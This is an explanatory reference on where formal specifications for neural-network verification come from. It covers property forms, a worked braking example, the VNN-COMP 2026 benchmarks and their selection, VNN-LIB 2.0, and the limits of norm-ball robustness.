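# Where Formal Specifications for Learned Components Come From

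## What does a verifier check, and why must someone else supply the specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software behaves as its designers require. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks. A proof about a network requires the network itself and an exact statement of what the network must do. Training produces the network but not the statement, so a person or another program has to supply the statement. The proof shows only that the network satisfies this statement, so its value depends on how well the statement captures what the designers require.

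A learned component is one part of a larger system, and engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. It is usually a neural network, which is a chain of layers that each multiply their input numbers by weights, add constants and apply a simple nonlinear function. That function is most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples closely enough. The result is a fixed mathematical function f, which takes a list of numbers (such as pixel values, distances or speeds) and returns another (such as a score for each label or a steering angle).

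Someone can know every weight of f without knowing what f does. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), compare two tiny networks of the same shape. One has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03, and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It appears to approximate the same function, but nobody can tell by reading the weights how large the error is or where it is largest.

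### The form of a property

A verifier is a program that settles questions of that sort. It takes a network and a property, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write in the standard form:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P defines which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q is what the output must meet for those inputs. A specification is the set of all properties that a component must have.

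The verifier either proves the property for every covered input, finds a counterexample (an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false), or stops without an answer, usually because time has run out. The field's annual competition scores tools on these outcomes. In 2026, a correct proof or counterexample scored 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" scored nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition's files state each property as a description of a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

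Testing is weaker than verification because a test runs the network on one input at a time, and any region of real numbers contains infinitely many. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes verification by the provable guarantee its results carry. Providing that guarantee can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so every extra neuron can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which is why verifiers can time out.

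### A braking network, by hand

Suppose a car carries a network that receives one number, the distance x in metres to a stationary obstacle, and returns a braking command between 0 (none) and 1 (full):

f(x) = max(0, 1 − x/50).

This is a single ReLU neuron with weight −1/50 and constant 1. An engineer wants the car to brake firmly when an obstacle is near, and writes the property that f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x from 0 to 20.

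A verifier can prove the property by pushing the whole interval through the network. If x lies between 0 and 20, then x/50 lies between 0 and 0.4, so 1 − x/50 lies between 0.6 and 1. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the smallest possible output is f(20) = 0.6, and the property holds. If the engineer had chosen the range 0 to 30, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x = 30, where the output is only 0.4. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses a much refined version of this bound calculation and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

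If the car is travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/2a = 900/16, or about 56 metres. The network commands no braking beyond 50 metres, and only 0.2 at 40 metres. If the command scales the deceleration, braking over the last 50 metres reduces the square of the speed from 900 to 500, and the car hits the obstacle at about 22 m/s. The same network would have stopped the car in time from any starting speed below 20 m/s. The property holds in both cases because it has no term for speed and does not cover x = 40, so a correct proof of it does not show that the car will stop in time.

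Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the component meets the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what is needed. NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as evaluating documents such as requirements to make sure they define the right behaviours. In the example, verification succeeded, but nobody had attempted validation.

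Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the gap between the two for software in general. A requirement is a condition on the world, such as that the car does not hit the obstacle. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the world. Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, adds that a specification may mention only features of the world that the machine shares. Speed is not an input of the braking network, so no specification for this network alone can mention it. The designers would have to add speed as an input or keep the car below 20 m/s, and a verifier does not propose such changes.

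A specification can go wrong in three ways, and small changes to the example produce each of them.

- It is **incomplete** when it is silent about a harmful case. The original property is incomplete at 40 metres and 30 m/s.
- It is **over-strict** when it forbids acceptable behaviour. Suppose the engineer extends the range to 100 metres. A car at 10 m/s needs about 6 metres to stop, so a network that satisfies the new property brakes hard for no reason and invites a collision from behind.
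- It is **based on a false assumption** when it relies on something untrue of the world. Suppose the engineer adds speed and demands full braking from 56 metres at 30 m/s. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 112 metres.

False assumptions are the hardest of these to find by reading the specification, because they often appear nowhere in it. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a university course by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), gives a simplified analysis of one such case, the 1993 accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904. The requirement was that reverse thrust should be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification made it available exactly when sensors detect pulses from the wheels. This meets the requirement only on the assumption that an aircraft moves on the runway exactly when its wheels turn. The assumption can fail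 on a wet runway, where tyres can skate on a film of water.

### Why nobody writes down the whole rule

All of this applies to ordinary software too. Learned components add a difficulty of their own: engineers mostly train a network where they could not write the rule. Bollig takes a classifier of animal pictures. Correctness would mean that it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, and a formal specification would have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show a dog. Anyone who could do that "probably would not need a neural network anymore". A complete specification would be the missing program. (There are exceptions. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, imitate a table that already existed.)

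Pedestrian detection is the usual example in the safety literature. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* that a full definition of a pedestrian would have to account for distance, orientation, partial concealment and the natural variety of human shapes and poses. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", and considers writing "person" instead to match the actual intent. Read literally, the dictionary definition would exclude someone in a wheelchair.

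Huang and colleagues say a network errs on an input when its top-scoring label differs from the one a human judge would give. This definition looks formal, but a verifier cannot evaluate it, because it depends on a person's judgment of infinitely many images rather than on a formula. In practice, researchers replace the judge with the assumption that two nearly identical inputs deserve the same label.

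In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that training data cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative and often contains few dangerous situations. They also estimated how many of the software-checking methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, still apply without a specification. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they found that only about half of the verification and testing methods apply, even if people can read the component's inner workings. If there is a specification but people cannot read the component, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods do, since many of those depend on a human reading the code.

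### Partial specifications

The usual response is to settle for a partial specification, which states conditions that every correct component must meet but that an incorrect one may meet too. Devanbu and colleagues note that such specifications are common in ordinary software, where no program should follow a null pointer (a reference to nothing), whatever its purpose. Their example for networks is a maximum steering angle. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposes relaxing the standard's demand for complete specifications for perception components, and requiring partial ones where possible. Its example is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a condition that can filter out false detections. A verifier could use that condition only if the network, or some program around it, computed a height from the pixels.

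Partial specifications are useful, but proving that a component meets one is limited evidence that it works. A counterexample to a necessary condition proves that the component is faulty, while a proof of the condition rules out only one fault. The braking property, for example, is a partial specification, and a network that returns 1 for every distance satisfies it while never letting the car move. Someone has to add a condition that limits unnecessary braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the published safety argument for a pedestrian emergency braking system with a learned detector, includes one. It requires the detector to perform satisfactorily in normal use and, to prevent "ghost braking", to reject input unlike its training data. A verifier can't yet check either requirement, because "satisfactorily" and "unlike" still need definitions.

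### An early map

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) collects the partial specifications that researchers had stated or implied up to then and sorts them by meaning into overlapping classes. The last column of the table gives the number of system runs one must examine to detect a violation.

| Class | What it requires | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
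| System-level | The whole system keeps a condition | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | Usually one |
| Input-output robustness | Small input changes leave the output the same or similar | A slightly altered image keeps its label | One around a fixed input, otherwise two |
| Input-output relation | A precondition guarantees a postcondition | Inputs in one region give outputs in another | One |
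| Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same meaning get the same output | A car remains "car" when it shifts in the picture | Two |
| Monotonicity | An order among inputs carries over to outputs | A higher income never hurts a loan application | Two |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway the decision | Groups have equal chances of approval | Many |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs resemble those used in training | A probabilistic program describes the expected scenes | Many |
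| Coverage | Tests exercise stated conditions | Particular neurons become active | One or many |
| Temporal | Behaviour over time follows a rule | A network with memory obeys a rule over a sequence of inputs | One |
| Learning algorithm | The training software is itself correct | A proof exposes a programming error in it | One |
| Semantic robustness | Scenes with similar content get similar outputs | Similar traffic scenes, turned into images, get similar results | Two |

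Properties that need more than one run are called hyperproperties, and until recently they were awkward to state. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language used to write the competition's properties, allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file before verification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this workaround and sets out a new version of the language that removes the limit.

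Some entries are also too strict when taken literally. Suppose a classifier had to keep its label under every small change to every possible input. Devanbu and colleagues show that it could then assign only one label, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. This is one reason researchers usually check robustness only in norm balls, which are small regions around chosen examples. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for writing and checking such properties, finds that the field still centres on robustness because it remains well defined where specifying the actual task is impractical.

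The braking property is an input-output relation, but the requirement it was meant to serve is system-level. Seshia and colleagues write almost exactly that requirement for an emergency braking system: whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any object in the environment exceeds Δ. They consider such statements much easier to write than a specification of perception, but it is difficult to derive the second from the first. Their own earlier work derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level property, but those constraints only showed where to look for counterexamples and did not specify the network. The toy proof covers only the first of the three proofs that Cordeiro and colleagues say a full argument needs: a proof about the network, a proof that this result still holds once real quantities are converted into the network's numbers and back, and a proof that the surrounding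 program is then safe.

The survey classifies properties by what they mean but doesn't cover where their contents come from. Somebody must choose Δ, the size of a "small" change, the order among loan applicants and the list of sensitive attributes, and a verifier will run on any values they choose.

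## Which kinds of specification do verifiers check today?

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Its organizers publish the networks and properties, so we can count what people give verifiers to check. An instance combines one property, one network and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track added six benchmarks with 245 instances.

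In their report on the 2026 results, Ladner and colleagues group the benchmarks by type of network. The table below groups the regular track by where each property came from. This grouping is original to this reference and is based mainly on the proposers' descriptions of their benchmarks.

| Origin of the property | Benchmarks | Distinct properties | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
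| Norm balls around images or feature vectors | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, Challenging Certified Training, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, YOLO, MalBeWare | 905 | 1,125 | 33% |
| Other regions built around data points | safeNLP, Distribution Shift, MetaRoom | 1,226 | 1,252 | 37% |
| ACAS Xu | ACAS Xu | 10 | 186 | 6% |
| Physics or control theory | ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve | 106 | 161 | 5% |
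| Domain rules and matching to a model | NN4Sys, Collins RUL, cGAN, LinearizeNN | 304 | 337 | 10% |
| Synthetic, or derived to test the verifiers | ReluSplitter, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL | 212 | 312 | 9% |
| **Total** | 24 | 2,763 | 3,373 | 100% |

About 70% of the instances start from a data point. The benchmarks in the second row, like the norm balls, require the same label throughout a region, but they define the region differently. MetaRoom covers the pixel values that can occur when a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the property covers every version that this network can produce within a range of settings.

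SafeNLP applies the approach to text. It starts with medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human, then produces variants of each sentence that keep its meaning, some by changing characters or words and others by having a language model rewrite the sentence. Another model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and SafeNLP finds the smallest box containing all the variants of one sentence. The classifier must give the same answer throughout the box, which also contains points that match none of the variants.

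SafeNLP supplies 32% of the instances, largely because of the competition's rules. The time limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours, and SafeNLP's 1,080 instances at 20 seconds each total exactly six hours. The scoring gives every benchmark equal weight, and by that measure the first two rows make up half of the track. ACAS Xu has 186 instances but only ten properties, four of which run on all 45 networks and six on one network each.

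The physics row includes ml4acopf, in which a network predicts settings for a power grid. The property limits how far those settings may violate constraints such as the balance of power at each node. The properties in LSNC-ReLU and cersyve are conditions for keeping a controlled system stable or safe.

Some properties are rules of the task. NN4Sys, for instance, includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and a larger input must give a larger estimate. Other properties compare a network with another model. LinearizeNN requires a controller for taxiing aircraft to stay within a margin of a simpler linear model. The cGAN benchmark requires a generated picture of a vehicle to show it at the requested distance. A second network measures that distance, so a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong.

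The last row has little to do with any application. SAT ReLU is meant to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. It encodes 100 random logic puzzles as networks without any training, and exactly 50 of the puzzles are known to have a solution. SoundnessBench does something similar by hiding counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

### Borderline cases

Several benchmarks could fit in more than one row. ReluSplitter takes properties from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and image classifiers, and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Its 120 instances could be grouped with ACAS Xu and the data-point regions, where their properties originate, but the table counts them as tests of verifiers because the proposers made them for that purpose. The Collins benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft parts, mixes rules with robustness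 around test data, and NN4Sys mixes rules with bounds on the prediction error.

The malware benchmark, MalBeWare, is the least certain entry in the table. Neither Ladner and colleagues nor Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its property. They say only that its networks classify malware from about 4,000 inputs. The table places it with the norm balls because that is the usual property for a classifier of this type. Without its 150 instances, the first row's share of the track would fall from 33% to 29%.

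### Instances chosen to suit the solvers

Tool authors vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and a benchmark needs support from at least half of them. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 benchmarks in the track in 2024. There were 16 in 2025. Of the eight that joined in 2026, seven had been in the extended track the year before, and the only new one consists of norm balls. The vote affects the smaller rows a good deal. In 2025, for example, the physics row would have held only cersyve, which has 12 instances.

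Many of these voters also write the benchmarks. People or teams that entered a tool in 2026 proposed at least 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including seven from the team behind the winner, α,β-CROWN. VNN-COMP also asks proposers for a script that generates instances from a random seed. This favours properties that a program can produce in bulk, which is easy to do from a dataset.

Proposers then filter what the script produces. The ViT benchmark checks small image classifiers built on the transformer architecture, and its proposers started from norm balls around test images. They ran projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most damages the correct answer. They dropped every image on which the attack succeeded and every image for which a basic version of their own method easily found a proof. From the remaining images, they kept 100 for each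 of two networks. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets also filtered out easy proofs in a similar way. In the CIFAR-100 set, they left in about 18% of instances with known counterexamples, to expose tools that wrongly report a proof.

In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, such a selection raised the share of timeouts from about 5% to 30%. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds, then sampled from them by running time.

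In other benchmark sets, the solver influenced the property itself. ml4acopf adjusted both the size of the input change and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. The resulting threshold reflects how hard it is to find a counterexample, and a grid engineer might tolerate a larger or smaller violation. The TLL benchmark draws both its output bound and the direction of the inequality at random. LSNC-ReLU checks stability in randomly chosen rings around the target state.

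This filtering suits a competition, because instances that every tool or no tool can solve do not help to rank the tools. It also means that the results do not measure how often networks meet their specifications. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the regular instances and found a counterexample in 1,182 of them (37%), but a different filter would have given a different percentage for the same networks.

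The proposers adapted some networks as well. The original database index in NN4Sys was a tree of small networks, where the first network chose which one to run next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original system.

### What the file format allows

Until 2026, every property also had to fit VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's language for properties. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, a typical property in this language requires that when each input lies in a range, each output lies in a range or compares in a fixed way with other outputs. Norm balls fit this form well but are tedious to write, since the format lists inputs one by one. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the file.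 The format also cannot refer to a dataset, so a benchmark built on 200 images needs 200 separate properties.

Anything outside this form required a workaround, such as merging two copies of a network to check monotonicity. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier cannot reuse what it derives about one copy when checking the other, and that the merged file is no longer the one engineers deploy.

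Power-flow equations contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 does not support, so the ml4acopf proposers attached a second part to the network that computes how far each prediction breaks the constraints. The LinearizeNN property compares the output with a function of the input, so its proposers added a connection that carries the input through to the output. Cersyve's files combine the safety condition with the controller and the equations of motion. In LSNC-ReLU, a small network is trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the verifier only has to handle simple ReLU functions.

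These workarounds make validation harder because an engineer who opens one of these property files may find only that some output must stay below a threshold. The formula behind that output, including any mistakes in it, is in the network file.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the new ACAS Xu benchmarks

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and the competition first used it in 2026. Version 2.0 allows several networks, inputs and outputs, and lets a property refer to values in hidden layers. A property can also state which type of number the network uses, which matters because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds.

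For example, the designers of the braking network from the previous section might require that braking never increases with distance. In VNN-LIB 2.0, they can declare the network f with input x, and then a second network with input x′, marked "equal-to" f. A counterexample is any pair for which x ≤ x′ but f(x) < f(x′). Because both runs are marked as using the same network, the verifier can share its bounds between them.

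A second keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights. Engineers get such a pair when they retrain a network or quantise it (store its weights with less precision). They can then require the two versions' outputs to stay close.

Roy and colleagues kept the first version's arithmetic of addition, subtraction and multiplication, so users still have to encode a formula with a sine in the network itself. The language also still has no way to refer to a dataset.

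The regular track does not yet depend on the new features of VNN-LIB 2.0. All 24 of its benchmarks also come in the old version, with workarounds where necessary. The extended track has four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, each with 50 instances. Two use ACAS Xu networks, one concerns adaptive cruise control, and one uses a network with several kinds of input.

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these four from their proposers. For the ACAS Xu pair, the best guide is the names and the two keywords. The monotonic set presumably runs one network on two encounters, one with a larger value of some quantity, and requires an output to follow the same order or the reverse. Someone has to choose the quantity and the direction, for example that the cost of advising "clear of conflict" should not rise as the other aircraft gets further away. The isomorphic set presumably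 compares two networks of the same structure and requires them to agree. Nobody has to decide what the right advice is, because one network serves as the standard for the other, but an error that both networks share would pass the check.

Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is still uneven. Only six tools scored in the extended track, and in the regular track, developers whose tools didn't support some constructs used the old files instead. The organisers aim to move to the new version entirely in 2027.

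### How far the competition represents practice

A research competition doesn't represent industrial practice, because its organisers want to compare the speed and scale of tools, and its entrants choose most of the material. The competition also deals with open-loop properties, which concern what a network returns for given inputs. It mostly leaves out closed-loop properties, such as whether a car steered by a network keeps a safe distance for the next ten seconds. Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU come closest to covering these, because their files include a model of how the system moves.

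There are some signs of industrial interest. Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark to give researchers a realistic case from future avionics, where manufacturers need approval from certification authorities. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) is a worked example for users of a commercial toolbox, and it takes its properties directly from the competition. CAISAR's developers report that companies have used their platform, but the cases are not public, so outsiders cannot sort those companies' properties by origin. The shares in the table may therefore differ a lot from those in industry.

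## Where did the norm ball come from, and which failures does it capture?

The norm ball, which is used in about a third of the competition's instances, comes from research on fooling image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published a method that produces one in a single step.

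In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input built to make the network's label differ from the true one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that only a person can supply the true label, so researchers fall back on the assumption from the first section that small changes to a labelled input don't change its true label.

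The assumption that every input in the ball shares the label at its centre suited people who build verifiers. They could state a complete property from a labelled input and a radius, without consulting an expert. By 2016, researchers were already trying to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input.

### The ball around one photograph

Let f be a network that gives a score to each label, x an input whose correct label is c, and ε (epsilon) the radius. The network is locally robust at x if:

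for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε then f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j.

The L-infinity norm, written ‖·‖∞, is the largest change in any single input number. Each number can therefore move by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box.

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Computers store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255. At ε = 8/255, every value may rise or fall by up to 8 levels. If a pixel's red value is 120, it can be anything from 112 to 128 inside the ball, regardless of how the other values change.

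If no value is close to 0 or 255, the ball contains 17^3072 (about 10^3780) pictures that a computer could store, as well as all the pictures with fractional values in between. The verifier has to show that "horse" outscores each of the nine other labels on all of them.

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for robust classifiers, uses a radius of 8/255 for the L-infinity norm and 0.5 for the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L2 ball allows one colour value to change by half its full range if no other value changes. It excludes a picture in which every value has changed by 8 levels, because the L2 distance is then about 1.74.

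### Who chose the radius?

The 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, using five arbitrary inputs and trying each at five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, the network gave the same advice throughout every ball. At the other two, it passed at 0.025 and failed at 0.05. The paper expected robustness to differ from input to input, and concluded that people would have to set the acceptable thresholds individually.

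Research on images mostly settled on one radius per dataset instead. A shared radius makes results comparable, but that doesn't justify choosing 8/255 in particular. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 around randomly chosen test images. Its description does not connect these values with dirt, glare or faded paint.

Other papers choose the radius based on the solver's results. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searches over 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then uses steps of 0.002 around the point where the verifier's result changes from "holds" to "broken". *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) repeatedly doubles the radius and then narrows the gap between success and failure; its stated aim is to find challenging instances. Like the filtered benchmarks in the previous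 section, radii chosen this way provide no information about the inputs that a deployed system will meet.

An engineer could derive a radius from a real disturbance, though this is much harder for rain than for camera noise. If a camera's maker guarantees that noise never shifts a pixel value by more than two levels, a radius of 2/255 covers that noise.

### When the ball is too small

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the ordinary variation between inputs fits inside such balls. Using MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they found that no test image fell inside a verifiable ball around any training image.

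One of their examples is a test image of the digit 1 whose closest training image is 0.53 away in the L-infinity norm. The network gives the label 8 to an altered image only 0.2 away from the same training image. This counterexample is closer than the test image, so no correct proof can extend from the training image as far as the test image.

The distances are large because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change in any single pixel. If a pen stroke shifts slightly to the left, some pixels turn from black to white and the distance jumps to nearly 1, although any reader sees the same digit. Geng and colleagues found that even the two closest images in each class were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

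Researchers usually draw balls around test images and don't expect them to reach anything else. But a car's camera almost never delivers an image from the test set, or one within 8/255 of it. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that local specifications cover the input space only sparsely and give no guarantee for inputs far from known ones. In the terms of this report's first section, a specification made of small balls is incomplete. (Geng and colleagues propose replacing the balls with patterns of active neurons, which belong with the mined specifications discussed later.)

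### When the ball is too large

Enlarging the ball creates the opposite problem, because it may then contain inputs whose true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a changed picture that a person would label differently but the network labels as before.

They built such examples for MNIST. Their program takes a digit, finds the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and uses it to guide changes to the original within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

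At a radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its images and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The method works even better under the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much. The program succeeded on 55% of images under that norm, with an average of about 26 pixels changed in each success.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had certified at a radius of 0.4. For 87% of MNIST test images, the proof guaranteed that the network would give the original label throughout the ball. As the proof would suggest, the network gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered images. But its labels matched the human labellers' on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand.

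The proof is mathematically correct. Suppose it establishes that the network labels every image in the ball a 3, but the ball contains an image that people read as a 5. The network is then certain to mislabel that image. The specification is over-strict because it rests on the false assumption that every image in the ball shows the same digit, and so it forbids the right answer.

Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks at that radius never did. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

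### Why no radius is right

The assumption behind the ball holds for an image if the radius is at most ε*, the distance from that image to the nearest one that people would label differently. But other images with the same true label lie outside the ball, and the network may get them wrong. If the radius exceeds ε*, the ball contains an image that a certified network must get wrong. Because ε* varies between images and depends on human judgment, a single radius for a whole dataset will usually be too small for some images and may be too large for others.

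A better measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had one could label a new image by finding the nearest labeled example. Bollig described the same circularity for complete specifications, since anyone who could write one would not need the network.

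Ordinary norms fall well short of such a measure. Tramèr and colleagues take a photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple, which changes the image by 19 in the L2 norm. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem at the standard radius of 8/255, about a thirteenth of 0.4. They ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, against their best CIFAR-10 network and asked people to label the pictures that fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures, and that people would therefore score only about 90%.

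The human study was small, so the 10% is rough. It may also be too low, because AutoAttack searches for pictures that fool a network, and a search for pictures that fool people might find more. If the estimate is about right, a network certified at 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 test image would be provably wrong somewhere in at least a tenth of its balls.

### What networks achieve now

Current networks are far from that point. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label holds throughout the ball. Ladner and colleagues report it for the six networks used in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The benchmark's proposer trained them with state-of-the-art methods. The timeouts reflect the 1,000-second limit mentioned earlier.

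| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

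Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard accuracy of the CNN-7 design by 26 points, so the network with the stronger guarantee mislabels 43% of unaltered photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. An engineer who required robustness at 8/255 would be accepting many everyday errors in exchange for protection against a specific kind of rare error.

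Timeouts make some comparisons uncertain, such as whether the wide or the narrower network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all of its undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one.

Testing networks with attacks gives higher robustness figures than proofs do. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 8/255. That network isn't one of those in the table. AutoAttack also combines only four attacks, so a different attack could still succeed on images the network classified correctly.

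The scores can also depend heavily on chance. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The networks had almost identical accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 points, but their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. The largest improvement Le and Cao found in eleven papers on certified robustness was 9.85 points, and none of those papers gave a confidence interval.

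This comparison is somewhat unfair to the eleven papers. Le and Cao describe ordinary training, without any method for making networks robust, and they chose radii at which the average score was falling from high to low, where networks differ most. They also checked only 100 images per network. A proof about one particular network still holds, but their result means that an engineer who retrains a network cannot assume the new version is about as robust as the old one, even if its accuracy is the same.

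### Does ball robustness predict other kinds?

A norm-ball specification would be more useful if networks that satisfy it also handled fog, blur or unfamiliar scenes better. Several studies from 2020 to 2022 compared robustness within the ball to robustness against these other changes. They mostly tested adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, so their results are only indirect evidence about certified networks.

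The link between the norm ball and real failures is best established for random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports that making a network more robust to worst-case changes in the L2 norm provably makes it more robust to random noise too. It adds that worst-case robustness can serve as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions, but not when the norm is a poor measure of the natural change.

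*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur, fog, snow and similar damage to photographs. These networks kept about the same fraction of their normal accuracy as ordinary networks did. On ObjectNet, which shows objects against new backgrounds, at new rotations and from new viewpoints, they kept a smaller fraction. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on accidental clues, which ObjectNet removes.

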